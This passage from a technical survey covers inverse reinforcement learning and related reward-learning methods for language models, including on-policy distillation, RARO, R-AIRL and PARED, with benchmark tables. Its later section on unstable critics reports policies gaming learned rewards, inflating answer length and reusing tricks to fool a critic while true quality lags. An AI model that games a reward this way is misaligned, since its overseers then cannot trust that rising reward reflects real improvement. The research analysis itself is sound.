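Log-probabilities are never positive, so without the subtraction a short answer tends to have a higher total than a long one. Subtracting largely removes this bias, and the difference measures what the second half of training changed. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts and learns from them by a simple policy gradient, with this difference as the reward.

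Suppose that, for a one-token answer, the halfway checkpoint gives the good answer a probability of 40% and the finished model gives it 60%. If a penalty of strength 1 keeps the new policy close to the finished model, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{tuned}} \times \pi_{\text{tuned}}/\pi_{\text{half}}$. The good answer gets a weight of $0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.9$ and the alternative $0.4 \times 0.67 \approx 0.27$, so the good answer's probability rises to 77%. Reinforcement learning continues the change that fine-tuning began, which helps if the change was an improvement but would also amplify any undesirable behaviour that the model was learning.

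The experiments used 100,000 demonstrations and four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On three sets of prompts, GPT-4o rated the new models' answers better than those of the fine-tuned models 55% to 67% of the time. Without the subtraction, the figure was 40% to 51%.

Giving each answer its whole reward at the end, instead of token by token, also lowered the scores. For Mistral-7B on one set of prompts, the win rate fell from 61.0% to 46.6%. In theory, both versions have the same average gradient, because the reward already earned depends only on the text so far and acts as a baseline, so dividing up the reward only reduces noise.

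Li and colleagues also prove that the true return rises by at least the gain in the inferred return, minus $2H$ times the largest error in any token's reward, where $H$ is the answer's length in tokens. For a 500-token answer and an inferred gain of 10, this guarantees an improvement only if every token's reward is accurate to within 0.01, which nobody can check without knowing the true reward.

*Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of reward but subtracts the log-probability under the pretrained model. The method allows training on new prompts that have no expert answers. For Mistral-7B, it raised the average score over four kinds of test from 30.0 after fine-tuning to 32.4. On the conversation test, the win rate rose from 4.6% to 13.2%, but only from 9.0% to 12.5% when corrected for length, so longer answers probably account for much of the raw gain.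 For Llama 3 8B, accuracy on graduate-level questions answered with step-by-step reasoning fell from 25.7% to 18.3%.

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier method that stayed closer to IQ-Learn. It added to the fine-tuning loss a temporal-difference penalty that ties together the values of successive tokens. The model could train on the expert's text alone, without generating its own. According to Zeng and colleagues, this kind of offline IRL performed well while keeping the model's answers more varied.

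### On-policy distillation

When the expert is another language model, the learner may have access to its probabilities as well as its answers. On-policy distillation uses them to grade text that the learner writes. The learner, usually called the student, answers a prompt. The teacher then computes how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens, given the student's text up to that point. The student's score is

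$$\sum_t \big[\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log\pi_{\text{student}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

If the student writes a wrong digit that it gave a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives that digit 0.01, the token scores −3.9. A token that both give a probability of 0.9 scores 0. The average total is at most 0, and equals 0 only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Like DAgger, the method uses the expert's feedback on states that the learner reaches, but a teacher model can easily score thousands of tokens. The teacher's probabilities supply the reward, so it doesn't have to be inferred. The score has the same form as Li and colleagues' reward, except that its second term changes with the student during training. Training therefore stops changing the student once it matches the teacher, whereas a fixed second term pushes the policy past the model it started from.

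Maximising this score minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, while ordinary fine-tuning minimises the forward one. The difference matters when the student can't represent everything the teacher does. Zeng and colleagues explain that minimising the forward divergence tends to spread the student's probability over all the teacher's options, while minimising the reverse tends to concentrate it on some of them. In the earlier example of drivers who pass a tree on either side, a student limited to a single normal distribution would aim at the tree if it minimised the forward divergence, but would choose a side if it minimised the reverse and the two options were far enough apart.

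On-policy distillation can't make the student better than the teacher, since the best possible student is an exact copy. It also requires the teacher's probabilities, which a human expert can't provide. The teacher's grades may also be less reliable when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would write.

### Preferences and automatic checkers

Developers more often learn rewards for language models from comparisons than from demonstrations. A person sees two answers to a prompt and chooses the better one. The reward model learns to predict these choices with the formula that T-REX used for ranked demonstrations, in which each answer's chance of being chosen is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximise this reward, with a penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO)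 skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

Zeng and colleagues point out that this is closely related to maximum-entropy IRL. A comparison is evidence that one answer is better than another, while a demonstration is evidence that one answer is better than all the alternatives taken together. If only two answers were possible and the reference policy gave them equal probability, the two likelihoods would be the same. In practice, a comparison can show which of two mediocre answers is worse, but a demonstration gives no direct evidence about how to rank the answers the expert didn't give.

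Some methods turn demonstrations into comparisons by labelling the expert's answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser. SPIN, a method from 2024, repeats this as the model improves. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues object that the expert's answer isn't always better. As the model approaches the expert's level, more of these labels will be wrong.

An automatic checker provides a reward without inferring it from behaviour. It runs a program against test cases or compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, and GRPO can optimise this reward. However, the reward reflects only what the checker tests. Zeng and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained only on such rewards, mixed languages in its text. Its developers used fine-tuning and preferences in later stages to correct this.

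Zeng and colleagues say that demonstrations usually cost more to collect than preferences, but *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes preferences as slow and expensive to collect, and expert answers as abundant in many fields. Both claims can be true, because writing a new expert answer takes longer than comparing two existing ones, but websites already contain many good answers.

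### What an explicit reward could add

If fine-tuning and IRL can be the same problem, learning a reward needs some other advantage to justify the extra work. One possible advantage is that the model can train on its own outputs, which reduces distribution shift. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) give this as a reason to learn a reward in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Cai and colleagues make a similar argument. But the model's own outputs contain no new information about what the expert wants, so training on them helps only if the reward is informative about them.

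Demonstrations may also leave out the expert's reasoning. A published solution to a mathematical problem rarely includes the failed attempts that came before it. If a model writes reasoning $z$ before its answer $a$ to a question $q$, the probability of the expert's answer is

$$\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_z \pi(a, z \mid q)$$

There are far too many possible pieces of reasoning to sum over. Fine-tuning on the answers alone avoids the sum by training the model to answer without reasoning. Rewarding only the answer also avoids it, but lets the model learn any reasoning that leads to good answers.

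A third explanation is that the reward may be simpler than the policy. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines four numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 6 and the target is 24, one solution is $6 \times 5 - 2 \times 3$. Checking it takes three operations, but there are up to 7,680 ways to order the numbers, choose the operations and place the brackets.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) argues that this gap between checking and generating explains much of the advantage of reinforcement learning in fine-tuning. Suppose a learner considers $10^{12}$ policies but only 1,000 simple rewards. If each reward has one optimal policy, the learner can ignore all but 1,000 of the policies. The amount of data cloning needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, so this restriction reduces it to about a quarter. Reinforcement learning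 doesn't create the missing information, but it finds a policy in the smaller set, which would be hard to search directly.

Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts, using preference data. Training the model on its own summaries, scored by a reward model, worked better than training it directly on the same comparisons. The advantage disappeared in two settings where writing a summary was about as hard as judging one. In the first, summaries were only two words long, which made writing easier. In the second, the score depended on overlap with a hidden reference summary, which made judging harder. These results support the explanation, but the models were trained on preferences, so the results don't show how large the effect is for demonstrations.

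In experiments that compare IRL with fine-tuning, the reward may include information that the fine-tuned model never received, such as another model's scores. The comparison then doesn't measure how much more IRL learns from the demonstrations alone.

### RARO: comparing answers with the expert's

Cai and colleagues' method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), needs only questions and expert answers. It uses GRPO to train a single language model in two roles, policy and critic. The policy reasons and then answers the question. The critic receives the question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, and reasons about which is the expert's. It doesn't receive the policy's reasoning.

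The critic gets a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy gets 1 when the critic mistakes the policy's answer for the expert's. The critic can also declare a tie, which gives each role a fixed partial reward. If the critic gets 0.55 for a tie, it should choose an answer only when its chance of being right is above 55%. Without the tie option, the critic would have to guess at random when the policy was as good as the expert, and the policy would train on noise.

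The researchers tested RARO on Countdown, on a broad set of mathematical problems called DeepMath, and on writing poems. They used Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion parameters for Countdown and 7 billion for the results in the other two columns. GPT-5 judged the poems against the expert's.

| Method | Countdown, correct | DeepMath, correct | Poems preferred to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
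| Fine-tuning on answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning with added reasoning | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Three rounds of DPO | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward from the model's own probabilities | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

For the third row, the original model wrote reasoning for each expert answer before fine-tuning. The DPO baseline treated the expert's answers as preferred to the model's own. The reward in the fifth row is higher when the model's reasoning makes the expert's answer more probable.

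RARO beat the best method without a checker by 13.7 percentage points on Countdown, 8.2 on DeepMath and 19.1 on poetry. The Countdown results also suggest that it taught the model to reason. RARO's accuracy rose from 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096, even though the model tested at 4,096 had trained with only 2,048. The fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7% at every limit. The RARO model tried combinations in its answers, rejected those that failed and went back to try others.

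Comparing the policy's answer with the expert's makes the critic's task easier in mathematics. If the answers are equivalent, there is little basis for preferring either. If they differ, at least one is probably wrong, and the critic only has to identify which. The expert's answer therefore partly substitutes for a checker. The comparison doesn't simplify the task in this way for poetry, so poetry is the best test of the setting for which RARO is intended, although the poetry result depends on a single AI judge.

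The critic remains useful after training. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model generated 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy reached 53.6%, compared with 41.3% for a single answer. But on Countdown, RARO needed more training steps than reinforcement learning with a checker, because the critic had to learn what a good answer looks like before it could provide a useful training signal to the policy.

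### R-AIRL: rewards for reasoning steps

Fanconi and colleagues start from demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a classifier to estimate the probability $D$ that a token belongs to good reasoning, then rewards the policy with $\log D - \log(1-D)$. The sparse version scores only the last token, the interval version every fifteenth, and the dense version all of them.

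Unlike GAIL, R-AIRL also counts the learner's text as a positive example if its final answer agrees with the expert's. The negatives are the learner's texts that reach a different answer and expert texts with errors inserted by the researchers. The labels are therefore a partial check on correctness, because on questions with one correct answer, agreeing with a reliable expert is nearly the same as being right.

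The tests covered school mathematics (GSM8K), questions from many academic fields (MMLU-Pro) and medical questions (MedReason). The table gives the percentage correct on held-out questions.

| Task and model | Fine-tuning | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
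| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

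The sparse version of R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine settings, and picking the best of its three versions, which differ in granularity, doesn't raise that count. But four of those wins were by only 0.4 to 1.7 points, within the margin of error, while the gains on GSM8K were about 14 to 16 points. A reward from a checker did better than every other method in all nine settings. If the expert's final answers are available and reliable, rewarding agreement with them directly would be simpler and might work just as well.

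The dense reward did worst with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where it scored 38.4%, less than half the score of the sparse reward. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisy. The training method also couldn't make full use of the token-level detail, because it averages the token rewards over each answer and, as is usual in GRPO, gives every token the same advantage.

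Unlike fine-tuning, learning a reward also provides a way to rank answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 tests. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the failed dense model on GSM8K, but that model still scored well below fine-tuning. The dense reward can also help find mistakes. When the researchers changed one number or operation in a correct solution, the reward fell most sharply within one token of the change 48% to 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. However, the classifier had seen the same kinds of change in training, so natural mistakes may be harder to find.

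*rePIRL* (2026) also learns rewards for individual reasoning steps by alternating updates to the reward and the policy. It reports better results than existing methods on mathematics and programming.

### PARED: a reward with eight features

How a neural critic scores answers is hard to inspect. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, went back to a small set of features chosen by a designer. Their method, PARED, describes each answer with eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter model, one is length, and the rest measure how much of the answer is about each of several topics. A logistic classifier uses these features, their squares and their products to learn to distinguish the expert's answers from the policy's. GRPO then trains the policy to produce answers that look like the expert's.

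In the main test, GPT-5.1 wrote demonstrations for the same kinds of prompt in one style for adults and another for children. Each audience had its own reward, and a single policy learned to write for both. A second test used prompts from UltraFeedback and demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model to the original, excluding ties.

| Training | Qwen, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen, 500 demonstrations | Gemma, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen, UltraFeedback |
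|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| PARED only | 72.1% | 64.6% | 51.7% | 71.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% | 61.8% | 66.6% |

Adding PARED after fine-tuning improved the results in every column of the table. PARED didn't use the expert's answers as training text at that stage, so the policy improved by training on its own answers. With 4,000 demonstrations in the main Qwen test, PARED alone did worse than fine-tuning, which suggests that its eight features miss much of what the expert's text contains.

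Part of the benefit may come from the larger model's scores rather than the demonstrations. To test this, the researchers also trained policies to maximise the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without inferring a reward. When they did this after fine-tuning on the 4,000 demonstrations, Qwen's win rate was 73.8%, compared with 85.8% under PARED, and Gemma's was 75.9%, compared with 61.8% under PARED. Learning how the expert balances the features therefore helped Qwen but not Gemma. The demonstrations also came from AI models, so despite the paper's title, these results don't show how well the method imitates people.

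### Style, length and unstable critics

A critic has to distinguish the expert's text from the learner's, and the easiest difference to detect may have nothing to do with quality. If the expert uses a particular layout, the critic can identify the expert's text by that layout, regardless of the argument. R-AIRL's labels are meant to prevent this by putting some of the learner's text among the positive examples, so that the critic can't succeed by recognising the writer.

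Fanconi and colleagues measured how much this matters with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, using the interval reward. When every expert text counted as good and every learner text as bad, the policy answered 31% of questions correctly. Adding a check for agreement with the expert's final answer raised accuracy to 56%, and raised the correlation between the reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Inserting errors into expert texts raised the correlation further, to 0.54. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from this partial check.

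One version of PARED fitted the reward once and left it unchanged while the policy trained. The reward's weights showed its mistake, which was to score longer answers higher. As a result, the policy's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, compared with 532 for the expert's. By then the reward rated the policy's answers above the expert's about 92% of the time, although the policy's win rate against the original model was only 58.1%. Refitting the reward to the policy's latest answers kept their length near 648 tokens and raised the win rate to 85.8%.

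Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7% even with a fixed reward. For PARED without prior fine-tuning, removing length and refitting the reward raised the win rate from 72.1% to 84.6%. Choosing features well can therefore matter as much as updating the reward.

As the critic in RARO was updated, it could forget tricks that the policy had used to fool it, and the policy could then cycle back to them. Cai and colleagues therefore draw half of the critic's examples from a memory of past answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath was 41.3% with the full method, 35.4% without this memory, and 36.9% when the critic judged answers one at a time instead of in pairs. Even with the full method, the rewards and held-out scores for poetry rose and fell during training, although the overall trend was upward.

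R-AIRL uses a similar memory and updates its critic three times for each update of the policy. In some runs the learned reward still rose while accuracy did not. A designer who watches only the reward can't tell that training has gone wrong, so a method that learns without a checker may still need one to decide when to stop. Fanconi and colleagues used correct answers on validation questions to choose which version of each model to keep.

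The finished rewards have been more reliable for choosing among existing answers. Fanconi and colleagues used rewards learned on each of their three tasks to rank answers from fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models, including answers to the other two tasks. The rewards came from Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and all 18 combinations beat choosing at random. Ranking is an easier test than training, because training can push a policy towards answers that the reward scores too highly, while ranking only selects from a fixed set.
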